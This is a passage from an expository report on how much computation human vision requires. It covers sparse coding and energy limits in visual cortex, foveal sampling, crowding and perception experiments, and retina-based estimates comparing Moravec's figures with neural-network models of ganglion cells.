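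In mice, the less active neurons seemed to matter less than in Tang and colleagues' monkeys. Yoshida and Ohki reconstructed images from the recordings slightly better when they used only the neurons most closely related to each feature than when they used all of them. But the reconstructions were rough, with a typical correlation of 0.33 between the pixels of the original and reconstructed images. Identifying an image among thousands is also a different test from reconstructing it, so the two results don't contradict each other.

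Some recordings fit the theory less well. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports spike recordings from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area. The neurons' responses ranged continuously from sparse to non-sparse. The 2019 review also cites studies of mice and monkeys in which V1 responses were not sparse. Tang and colleagues' half a percent is a reasonable figure for strong responses near the surface of monkey V1, but it can't be assumed to hold for the whole visual cortex, and it doesn't mean the other 99.5% of neurons are silent.

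### The energy available for spikes

Spikes use a lot of energy, which gives an independent way to estimate how many neurons can be active. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) made such an estimate for the human cortex, measuring energy in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use.

Brain scans of glucose consumption imply that the cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Most of this goes to general upkeep and to maintaining the voltage across the membranes of resting cells. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second, are left for pumping back the ions that move during spikes. One spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, counting its effects on the neurons that receive it, so the cortex can sustain about 3 billion spikes a second. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or about one every six seconds.

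Lennie takes 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. If all other neurons were silent, the energy supply would allow

0.16 / 50 ≈ 1/312

of the cortex's neurons to signal strongly at the same time. This is about 0.3%. The estimate depends on many uncertain quantities, such as how often a synapse fails to pass on a spike. When Lennie set several of them to rather extreme values that all made spikes cheaper, the sustainable average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which would let about 1 neuron in 53 signal strongly.

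The limit is looser for any one region, because the brain can direct more energy to where it is needed. Glucose consumption in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering display. Lennie calculates that this increase would support strong signals in 1.6% to 4% of visual neurons, and considers the lower figure more likely. In Tang and colleagues' monkeys, half a percent of the neurons responded strongly, which is well below 1.6%, so energy alone doesn't explain why so few did.

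The energy budget limits the total number of spikes, but not how many neurons produce them. An average of 0.8 spikes per second per neuron could come from 1 neuron in 63 firing at 50 per second, or from 1 in 6 firing at 5 per second. Most neurons therefore can't fire fast, but many could respond weakly, as the monkey recordings suggest they do.

### Why few active neurons need not mean a short description

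V1 has far more neurons than its input does, whereas the optic nerve has fewer fibres than the retina has cones. This suggests that V1 does not compress the image by reducing the number of neurons that carry it. DiCarlo and colleagues give a ratio of about thirty output neurons to each input neuron. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical studies that put the ratio of all V1 neurons to inputs at 200 or more. Zheng and Meister describe V1 as 10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each, which implies about 500 neurons for each fibre in the two optic nerves. The ratios differ partly because some include only output neurons.

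This expansion can make up for low activity. Suppose 100 input neurons are each on or off with equal probability, independently of one another. Their pattern carries 100 bits. Suppose they feed 3,000 neurons, of which only 0.5%, or 15, are on at once. There are about 2¹³³ ways to choose 15 neurons out of 3,000, so the sparse pattern can carry up to about 133 bits. The larger population can therefore represent every pattern of the smaller one with 15 active neurons instead of about 50. This takes fewer spikes, but the description still contains 100 bits.

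*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field's follow-up to their original model, examines codes of this kind, which have more features than the input has dimensions. In the two-pixel example, the image had two numbers and the code had three weights, two of which were zero. More features make it more likely that one of them will closely fit a given part of the image, as B did in that example.

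Researchers also look for compression by counting the independent ways V1 activity can vary. If V1 reduced every image to ten numbers and its neurons responded in proportion to them, the activity of thousands of neurons would vary in only ten independent ways. To count these, they treat the response to each image as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

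In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this method to about 10,000 V1 neurons in awake mice viewing about 2,800 natural images. To separate responses to the images from random activity, they showed each image twice and looked for variation that appeared both times. Variation in the nth direction was proportional to 1/n. Under this rule, directions 11 to 100 together hold about as much variation as directions 101 to 1,000, so there is no point after which the remaining directions are negligible.

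A reanalysis of the same data has weakened this conclusion. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that random activity can tilt the directions found by the original method away from those in which the response to the images varies most. In simulations where the true rate of decline was known, the original method made the variation appear to fall off too slowly, while their own method recovered the right rate. Applied to the mouse recordings, their method gave a slow decline at first and then one of about 1/n^1.2. At that later rate, each tenfold range of directions holds about 63% as much variation as the one before. Ten directions held about 30% of the total. In the published version (2025), they call the code substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested.

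Even so, about 70% of the variation was outside those ten directions. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, analysed the mouse recordings with a method that allows for curved surfaces, whose curvature principal component analysis can count as extra dimensions. They also conclude that the responses have many dimensions, which is evidence against the idea that V1 keeps only a few features.

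Studies of primates report similar results. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a decline close to 1/n in macaque V1, though from only 166 neurons and with the original method. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, 2025) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to scan volunteers who each saw about 10,000 natural scenes. They compared responses to repeated viewings of the same images and tested the results on held-out images. Image-related variation declined smoothly across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, and different people shared many of these dimensions. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, reports the same kind of decline over more than 1,000 dimensions in both human and mouse V1.

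Each of the smallest units in the human scans contains around 100,000 neurons, so the scans can't show how many neurons are active. Gauthaman and colleagues found a similar pattern, about ten times weaker, in a frontal region that isn't mainly visual, so the shape of the decline may not reveal much about vision in particular. A relatively small set of dimensions still accounts for most of the variation. The human results are evidence that visual cortex keeps many weak distinctions between images, but they are weaker evidence that it uses all of them.

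Activity can be sparse and still have many dimensions. If each of 1,000 images activated a different one of 1,000 neurons, only 0.1% of the neurons would be active at a time, yet the responses would vary along 999 dimensions. Responses in Yoshida and Ohki's mice were partway to this extreme, since the groups of neurons that responded to any two images typically overlapped by only about 5%. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, derive the 1/n decline mathematically from a trade-off between using little energy and coding efficiently. If they are right, the need to save energy could itself lead to activity with many dimensions.

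### The work of finding a sparse code

V1 therefore fits one of the four meanings of "sparse", sparse activity, fairly well. These recordings provide no good evidence that it compresses the image, although they can't rule out some loss of information. They don't test selective sampling, because the researchers placed the pictures where the neurons would respond to them.

Whether quiet neurons reduce the amount of computation is less clear. A neuron that stays quiet saves work for the neurons it connects to, and Lennie attributes about half the energy used by a spike to its effects on those neurons. But a quiet neuron has usually already combined the signals it received. A program that imitated V1 would have to do that work too, unless it could predict which neurons would stay quiet using less computation.

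Finding a sparse code can take more arithmetic than computing every filter. Olshausen and Field's procedure starts from the outputs of fixed filters. For 192 features and 256 pixels, computing these outputs takes about 98,000 FLOP per patch, counting one multiplication and one addition for each pair of feature and pixel. The procedure then adjusts every weight repeatedly, subtracting the part of its filter's output that the other features already account for. Because all 192 weights affect one another, each round of adjustment takes about 74,000 FLOP. Ten rounds would bring the total to about 835,000 FLOP, more than eight times as many as the filters alone.

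A program could avoid some of this arithmetic by skipping weights that are exactly zero. If only 19 of the 192 weights were nonzero throughout, ten rounds would take about 73,000 FLOP, and the whole procedure would need 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the filters. Neurons in the cortex could make the adjustments simultaneously through connections with their neighbours, which would save time but not reduce the number of operations.

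Applying the filters once and setting every output below a threshold to zero takes much less computation. Yoshida and Ohki's model of mouse neurons includes a somewhat similar step, which reduces weak responses and boosts strong ones. In the two-pixel example, a threshold of 4.5 would turn the filter outputs 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0 and 5, which is close to the best code. But if the right pixel went dark, leaving an image of 3 and 0, the outputs would be 3, 0 and 1.8, and the same threshold would delete them all. Lowering it to 2.5 would keep the 3, but it would also keep all three outputs for the original image. No single threshold picks out the right feature in both cases, so the program has to do at least some of the extra work of comparing features.

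## How much detail do people see at a glance?

In everyday vision, the eye samples the scene selectively before any signal reaches the cortex. Zheng and Meister suggest a simple demonstration in which a reader keeps looking at one letter on a page and can recognize only a few letters on either side of it.

### How sharpness and colour fade away from the fovea

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest patterns that people can detect. They mounted a screen on rails and slid it towards or away from 18 people, which changed the number of pixels in each degree of the visual field. Fine stripes appeared in one of two time intervals, and the viewer said which. At the fovea, people could detect black and white stripes at up to 94 pixels per degree on average, and individual results went as high as 120. Screen makers often assume a limit of about 60,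 based on the standard eye chart.

| Pattern | Limit at the fovea (pixels per degree) | Limit 10 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 94 | 41 |
| Red and green | 89 | 18 |
| Yellow and violet | 53 | 11 |

At 20 degrees the black and white limit had fallen to about 22. Sharpness falls away from the fovea because the cones are sparser and each ganglion cell combines signals from a wider area. Colour detail falls about twice as fast, but people still see colour at the edge of the visual field nearly as well as at the fovea if the coloured patch is large enough.

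Eye movements make up for much of this. In natural viewing, people move their eyes three or four times a second, according to *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020). Someone who wants to read a shop sign can therefore bring it onto the fovea within about a third of a second. Zheng and Meister think the whole scene feels sharp because people find detail wherever they look and assume it was there all along. Psychologists call this "subjective inflation".

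### How much the eye saves by sampling selectively

Suppose a camera had to capture everything that the sharpest-eyed person could see, wherever that person might look. It would need 120 samples per degree over a visual field of about 180 by 130 degrees:

(120 × 180) × (120 × 130) = 21,600 × 15,600 ≈ 340 million samples

The camera would take about 340 samples for each of the million fibres in one optic nerve. It's tempting to conclude that the eye throws away more than 99% of the image. But most of the gap comes from assuming that vision is equally sharp everywhere. In the curve that Ashraf and colleagues fitted to their results, resolution depends on the distance e from the point of gaze, in degrees:

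R(e) = R₀ / (1 + k × e)

R₀ is the resolution at the fovea. For black and white patterns, resolution falls 2.3-fold at 10 degrees, which makes k about 0.13. The number of samples needed per square degree, R², is therefore about a fifth of the foveal value at 10 degrees and about 1/77 of it at 60 degrees. If resolution keeps falling in the same way beyond 20 degrees, where the measurements stop, a foveal value of 120 samples per degree gives a total of roughly 8 million samples for the whole field. That is about 40 times fewer than foveal resolution everywhere would require.

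The remaining gap, between 8 million samples and a million fibres, is hard to interpret. Several types of ganglion cell cover the same spot, so a million fibres cover fewer than a million separate places. But each fibre keeps signalling while the eye moves, so it can carry information about many places within a second. Even tiny eye movements may add detail. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* reports that 16 people could resolve shapes finer than the spacing of their cones after the researchers corrected the optical blur in their eyes.

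The sample count is also somewhat too high. A rectangle of 180 by 130 degrees contains 23,400 square degrees, more than half the full sphere around a person's head. People can also sometimes detect a pattern too fine for them to see correctly, because it looks like a distorted, coarser one.

For a machine, the factor of 40 is a reduction in N, the number of elements in the formula for computing power. A sensor with dense pixels in the middle and sparse ones at the edge would achieve this reduction without first examining the skipped pixels. The machine would still have to compute where to point the sensor, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many operations each sample needs.

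### Why letters blur together

A letter away from the fovea can be large enough to read on its own but unreadable when other letters surround it, an effect called crowding. In *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023) flashed rows of three letters for 150 milliseconds and asked people to name the middle one. An eye tracker ensured that nobody looked directly at the letters. The researchers adjusted the spacing between letters until people were right 70% of the time.

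The spacing people needed between letters grew in proportion to the distance from the point of gaze, apart from a small constant. Across several modern studies, it averages about 0.3 times that distance when the letters lie on a line leading outwards from the point of gaze. At 10 degrees, the letters must therefore be about 3 degrees apart. By Ashraf and colleagues' measurements, that gap spans about 120 pixels at the finest resolution people can detect there. Crowding therefore does much more than poor sharpness to stop people from recognizing things out of the corner of the eye.

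Because the spacing follows a simple rule, researchers can work out how many letters would fit into a person's visual field without crowding one another. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* (Kurzawski, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports 302 letters for one participant and 748 for another. People with a larger area V4 could fit more letters, but the sizes of V1, V2 and V3 made no difference. The size of V4 explained 43% of the variation between people. In V4, each letter seems to need about 2 square millimetres of cortex, or a quarter of a million neurons.

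Spacing alone would limit people to several hundred letters at a glance, but nobody can name that many. Viewers in Sziklai's experiment mostly named two objects in half a second. If crowding arises in V4, earlier areas have already processed the letters separately before they blur together. *The hierarchical sparse selection model of visual crowding* goes further and proposes that fine detail survives crowding but that people can use only a little of it. In either case, crowding limits what people can recognize but doesn't much reduce the computation in early visual areas.

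### Experiments in which people miss large changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change when something briefly interrupts the view. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* calls a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin one of the most dramatic examples. An experimenter stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. As they talked, two people carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different man took the experimenter's place behind it. About half of the 15 pedestrians did not notice.

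Inattentional blindness occurs even when nothing interrupts the view. In 1999 Simons and Christopher Chabris asked 192 people to watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and 46% of the viewers failed to report it.

People in both experiments may have seen more than they could later report. A pedestrian may have seen the first man's face clearly and never compared it with the second man's. A viewer may have seen a dark shape without working out what it was. So the experiments are better evidence about attention and memory than about how much the visual system processes.

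Cohen, Botch and Robertson tested whether people notice missing colour when they look at a scene for longer than a glance. In their study, 160 people wearing virtual-reality headsets looked around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street dance. During the last of five 20-second scenes, the program faded the colour from everything outside a circle that followed the person's gaze. For the final 8 seconds, everything outside the circle was entirely grey. The researchers then asked people whether they had noticed anything.

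| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

The smallest circle covers less than 5% of the visual field. When the researchers showed people the grey surroundings again and told them what to look for, everyone could see the difference. So the cones had delivered the colour signals, and people had missed the grey because they weren't paying attention to it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the change and detected it on about half the trials when the circle had a radius of about 37.5 degrees.

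However, 70% of people did notice the change with the smallest circle. The experiment shows that people can fail to notice when colour disappears, but not that they never saw it. Memory may also play a part. In a follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) found that 33% of people noticed the loss of colour when a familiar view had prepared them for the scene, compared with none of those who saw a blank grey image first. Each group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

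### Different pictures that look the same

Another way to find out what detail people lose is to change a picture and see whether they notice. In 2011 two neuroscientists at New York University wrote a program that divides a photograph into overlapping regions, which get larger with distance from where the viewer is looking. Within each region, the program averages combinations of edge-detector responses. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until all the averages match the photograph's. The result is accurate in the middle and scrambled towards the edges.

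Four viewers looked at two such pictures made from the same photograph, each for a fifth of a second, and then saw one of them again. They could not tell which of the two it was as long as the regions were no wider than about half their distance from the point of gaze. Neurons in V2 combine signals over areas of about this size, so the visual system seemed to lose all finer detail by that stage.

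In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) noticed a gap in this argument. The viewers had compared synthetic pictures only with one another, never with the original photograph. Two synthetic pictures could look alike and still look different from the original, just as two patches of television static look like each other but not like a street. Wallis and colleagues showed eight people three pictures in a row and asked them to pick the odd one out. When the pictures were of an original and a synthetic version with V2-sized regions, everyone did far better than chance.

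The result depended on what was in the picture. In textures such as grass and gravel, the regions could be about 0.36 times as wide as their distance from the point of gaze before people noticed. For pictures with buildings, faces or writing, the figure was 0.22, about the same as for the areas that V1 neurons respond to. In a second test, the researchers scrambled a single patch 6 degrees from the point of gaze. People could hardly detect a scrambled patch almost 5 degrees in radius if it lay in a texture, but they easily spotted smaller ones that broke up the outline of an object. A machine that discarded detail according to distance alone would therefore either lose things people can see or keep a lot of detail they can't. To do better, it would have to examine the content first.

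*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a synthetic picture must keep from a photograph to look the same. The photographs covered about 54 by 42 degrees of the visual field, and two programs made synthetic versions of them. One program matched only local average brightness, while the other also matched the average strength of edges at four angles and six sizes. For most people to mistake a synthetic picture for the original, the number of averages had to equal 20% of the number of pixels for the first program and about 35% for the second. When people compared two synthetic pictures that both started from noise, 2.6% was enough for the second program. Comparing only synthetic pictures can therefore underestimate the information needed by more than a factor of ten.

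The saving here is only three- to fivefold, compared with 40-fold in the calculation above. One reason is that the screen had only about 48 pixels per degree, too few to show the finest detail the fovea can see. The regions also overlap, so some of the averages are redundant.

### The case that people see more than they can report

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five of them, though many insisted they had seen them all. Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate which row to report. People could usually name three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know the row in advance, about nine of the 12 letters must have been available when the tone sounded. When he delayed the tone by a second, the advantage almost disappeared.

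Each letter was one of about 20 consonants, so it carried a little over 4 bits. People therefore had about 40 bits available for a moment and could report about 20.

The philosopher Ned Block takes experiments like Sperling's as evidence that people experience more than they can report. On his account, people experience the specific shapes of most of the letters but can name only a few because only a few enter working memory. His opponents reply that the detail might have been stored unconsciously until the tone brought one row into awareness, and that before the tone people experienced only "some letters". The results fit both accounts, but they show that the visual system processed far more of the letters than people named.

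*Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* (Haun, Tononi and colleagues, 2017) also rejects the view that rich experience is an illusion. Participants in standard experiments answer narrow questions, and they may see complex shapes and spatial relations that they aren't asked about. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* suggests studying free descriptions and drawings instead. *What is visible across the visual field?* (Haun, 2021) used a computer model of human sensitivity to contrast and colour to estimate what is visible in natural scenes. In the model, vision was coarser outside the fovea, but colourfulness and sharpness differed little across the field. An edge outside the fovea can look crisp if it is as sharp as that part of the eye can register.

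Memory for pictures is another reason to doubt that people take in little. In an older study, people who had looked at 10,000 pictures could pick out the one they had seen from a pair 83% of the time. But the two pictures were usually so different that remembering "a dog on a beach" would have been enough. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) reports a harder test. People saw 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then tried to pick out the ones they had seen from pairs of one old and one new object. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the new object was of a different kind, 88% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state or pose.

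People must have kept some visual detail to do this, although the test doesn't show how much. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes a similar test with 400 pictures of doors, in which accuracy fell by 20% from about 85% when the researchers removed the details around the doors. Brady and colleagues' result also doesn't require people to take in information quickly. At 10 bit/s, five and a half hours would provide 198,000 bits, or 79 for each object. Telling apart two objects that differ in one visible feature takes far fewer bits than that.

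### Is the rest of the scene a summary?

Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, try to explain why people feel they see a scene in rich detail and yet fail to notice things in it. They argue that people see more than the handful of objects they can attend to and remember, but much less than they think. Around those few objects, people perceive a summary, such as the average size or angle of a group of things, the texture of a surface, or the general type of scene. A person looking at one face in a crowd would have a rough idea of the crowd's colours and mood, but would not see the particular features of most of the other faces.

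This would explain why people don't notice when gravel is scrambled. It doesn't explain Wallis and colleagues' results with street scenes as well, because people noticed changes that preserved the averages. Wallis and colleagues call it premature to explain how a scene looks by such summaries, although they accept that the summaries predict many of the mistakes people make away from the fovea. A summary that also preserved the outlines of objects might pass their test.

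Medical Xpress (2016) reports the more basic objection that the three researchers tie experience to what people can remember and use in decisions. If people can experience more than that, as Block believes, a person's failure to report something can't show that they didn't see it. Cohen acknowledged that experience is very hard to measure separately from the ability to report it. One group of experiments had seemed to get round this problem. In them, people could judge how varied the colours of unattended letters were without remembering the attended letters any less well. But *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence that such judgments do impair that memory when they are made further from the point of gaze.

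### What a machine would have to compute

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a machine that only has to match people on visual tasks. To match Sperling's viewers, it must be able to name the letters in any row after the picture has gone. It could recognize all 12 letters at once, or store the image and recognize only the row it is asked about. The second method requires recognizing a third as many letters, whatever the viewers experienced. To match Wallis and colleagues' viewers, it would have to preserve the outlines of objects that are well away from the point of gaze.

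The two sides disagree about what a machine would need to match human experience. If Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher are right, it needs detailed descriptions of a few attended objects and summaries of everything else. Later stages would then process far fewer numbers. The early stages would save less computation, because a program has to compute edge responses before it can average them. Broderick and colleagues' second program, for instance, applies 24 kinds of edge detector across the picture to produce its averages.

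If Block is right, the machine must also represent the particular shapes of things that the person isn't attending to, which would take more computation in the later stages. But by the rough calculation above, about 8 million samples would still be enough for even the richest experience, because nobody can see detail at a glance that the eye didn't pick up. So whichever side is right, a machine with a fovea could use about one-fortieth of the 340 million samples that the uniformly sharp camera takes.

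The further savings from the summary view are harder to estimate. In *The Bandwidth of Perceptual Awareness Is Constrained by Specific High-Level Visual Features*, Cohen et al. (2022) altered pictures and found that a very small fraction of the features in the later layers of image-recognition networks was enough to predict almost perfectly which alterations people would notice. A machine that kept only those features would have little to store or pass on, but it would still have to run the earlier layers to compute them. An engineer could leave out only the parts of the network that don't contribute to those features.

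## What do estimates based on the retina give?

The retina is the earliest stage of vision and the easiest part of the brain to base an estimate on. Researchers can control the light that reaches it and record the spikes it sends out. Signals also pass through it almost entirely in one direction, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). If a program can do the retina's job, the amount of computation it uses gives a functional estimate for one small piece of the brain. Researchers can then scale up that estimate.

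### Moravec's billion instructions a second

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he treats each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as reporting on one patch of the image. A fibre signals that the light in its patch differs from place to place, which indicates an edge, or from moment to moment, which indicates motion. Moravec assumes that the retina handles about ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion, so the retina's work comes to

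10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The simplified ganglion cell described earlier subtracts the average of eight neighbouring pixels from a central one. This takes seven additions, a division and a subtraction, or 9 FLOP. A computer also needs other instructions to fetch the pixels and store the result, and many detectors cover more than nine pixels, so a hundred instructions is a reasonable allowance for one simple feature.

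Moravec then multiplies by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. This gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Twenty years earlier, he had made a similar estimate for the visual system alone, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and that it is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average from every point. At ten images a second, the visual system would apply 10,000 of these operations a second to a million-pixel image. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time, took at least 160 seconds for each operation. Matching human vision would therefore take 1.6 million PDP-10s, each running about a million instructions a second, or about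 1.6 × 10¹² instructions per second in total.

Moravec cut this figure about tenfold because a program may not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Skipping computation in this way corresponds to setting the factor *a* to about 0.1 in the formula for computing power. He gave no measurements to support this number. His own program for steering a robot vehicle already computed only what it needed to track objects and judge their distance, and it still took several minutes per frame.

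### What the estimate assumes about the retina's job

Selective sampling saves more than this in Moravec's calculation, although he doesn't mention it, because he starts from only a million fibres. At 1,000 instructions per second per sample, the uniformly sharp camera described earlier would need 3.4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second for its 340 million samples, which is 340 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The machine with a fovea would need 8 × 10⁹ for its 8 million samples.

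Moravec's figure also assumes that the retina's job is to deliver a short list of features. Each fibre signals one feature ten times a second, and the program doesn't have to reproduce the spikes that carry it. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so 10⁹ instructions a second allow only ten per neuron each second, far too few to simulate a neuron. Moravec says his estimate for the brain is for very efficient programs that do the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

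A machine that needs only one or two particular features can use much less computation still. Moravec reports that a computer running a million instructions per second could track a white line through live video, while following a road took about 100 million. He expected a billion, the same as his figure for the retina, to be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. But a program can be limited to so few features only if its designer knows in advance which ones the machine will need.

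### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict when ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith calculates the cost of two of them.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of an image, to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. The network took in 50 by 50 pixels. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the limit of 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability.

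Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled the firing of primate ganglion cells, which are a better guide to human ganglion cells than non-primate ones are. Their recurrent network, which feeds its previous activity back into itself at every step, captured about 80% of the explainable variation in firing.

The convolutional network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, whether it predicts the responses of one cell or several. Most of this computation is in the first layer, which processes the image for all the cells. An additional cell adds computation only in the last layer, so the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network.

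| Cells sharing the network | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10, as in a typical experiment | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 676 | 2.04 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2,500 | 2.24 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹² |

Carlsmith uses the last row, with one cell for each input pixel, and rounds it to 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina. He says he has no clear way to choose the number of cells. Stephen Baccus, one of the network's designers, could easily imagine scaling the network up to 676 or 2,500 cells, but the experiments recorded only 5 to 15 cells at a time.

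The recurrent network takes a patch of 31 by 31 pixels as input and has two layers of 50 units each. It uses about 110,000 FLOP per step, and each step covers 0.83 milliseconds, so it needs about 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share this network and counted one network per cell, which gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a retina.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. They could be too low, because neither network does everything a retina does. Researchers trained both networks on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and neither network adapts to changes in lighting. The networks may also need to reproduce how neighbouring cells tend to fire together. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), Chichilnisky, whose Stanford laboratory is developing an artificial retina, said that nobody could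 yet reproduce every spike in every condition. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even that might not be enough data.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The recurrent network's cost per cell can be broken into parts and compared with Moravec's.

| | Moravec | Recurrent network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per second | 10 | 1,200 | 120 |
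| Operations to apply one filter | 100 | 1,900 | 19 |
| Equivalent number of filters per update | 1 | 58 | 58 |
| Operations per second for each cell | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 130,000 |

The 120-fold difference in update rate comes mainly from the requirement to predict exactly when spikes occur. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a network that predicts its timing has to take steps of about that length. But ten updates a second is too few even for a machine that only has to deliver features, because people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Capturing that flicker takes at least 100 updates a second, one while the light is on and one while it is off for each flash. About a factor of ten therefore comes from capturing visible flicker, and the remaining factor of 12 comes from the precise timing of spikes.

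The other two ratios, which multiply to about 1,100, reflect the size of the network. One filter covering all 961 pixels of the patch takes about 1,900 FLOP, and the network has 50 of them, plus the connections among its units. Some of this computation may be necessary, since real ganglion cells do more than apply one filter. But Batty and colleagues were trying to predict spikes accurately, and their result doesn't show that a smaller network would fail.

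Carlsmith gives another reason to suspect that the retina networks are larger than they need to be. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 60 times as many numbers as the convolutional retina network. Run ten times a second, it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the retina network, so it uses about 120 times less computation for each number it takes in. Yet it has to detect edges, as the retina does, and also recognize objects. The comparison is loose, because EfficientNet-B2 doesn't have to predict the timing of anything, but it suggests that the retina networks could be ten or even a hundred times larger than necessary.

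More sharing between cells could lower the convolutional network's figure by at most another factor of ten. Going from 676 cells to 2,500 adds about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly a million for each extra cell, so each cell would still need about 10⁶ FLOP/s even if the rest of the network needed no computation. The recurrent network's figure might fall further, since Carlsmith assumes no sharing. If ten cells could use the same units, it would fall to about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, close to that of the convolutional network.

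Moravec's figure, on the other hand, leaves out several things the retina computes:

- **Anticipating motion.** Signals take time to pass through the retina, so its response to a moving object ought to lag behind the object's image. In experiments, ganglion cells compensate for this delay.
- **Noticing an omission.** When a light flashes regularly, ganglion cells settle into its rhythm, and some signal when an expected flash doesn't come.
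- **Adapting to light.** Daily light levels vary by a factor of about a billion, while a spiking neuron's output varies by a factor of only about a hundred. The retina adjusts its sensitivity so that its output stays useful.
- **Suppressing vision during eye movements.** When the eyes jump, the image sweeps across the retina too fast to be useful, and the retina helps to suppress the signal.

Adaptation probably takes little computation. Meister says a model with three variables reproduces it to about 80%, and that it happens over seconds to minutes. If a program updated each variable ten times a second for all 6 million cones, at 10 FLOP per update, adaptation would need 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. That is almost twice Moravec's total, but less than 1/5,000 of what the convolutional network uses.

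The other computations are harder to estimate. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, but each fibre belongs to a single cell and carries only that cell's feature, so the estimate doesn't need to be multiplied by 20. It rises only if the average feature takes more instructions to compute than an edge. If it took ten times as many, the total would rise tenfold. Carlsmith would be surprised if the missing functions alone accounted for four or five orders of magnitude.

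Allowing ten times as many updates and ten times as many instructions per feature raises Moravec's figure from 10⁹ to 10¹¹ operations per second, and adaptation barely changes the result.

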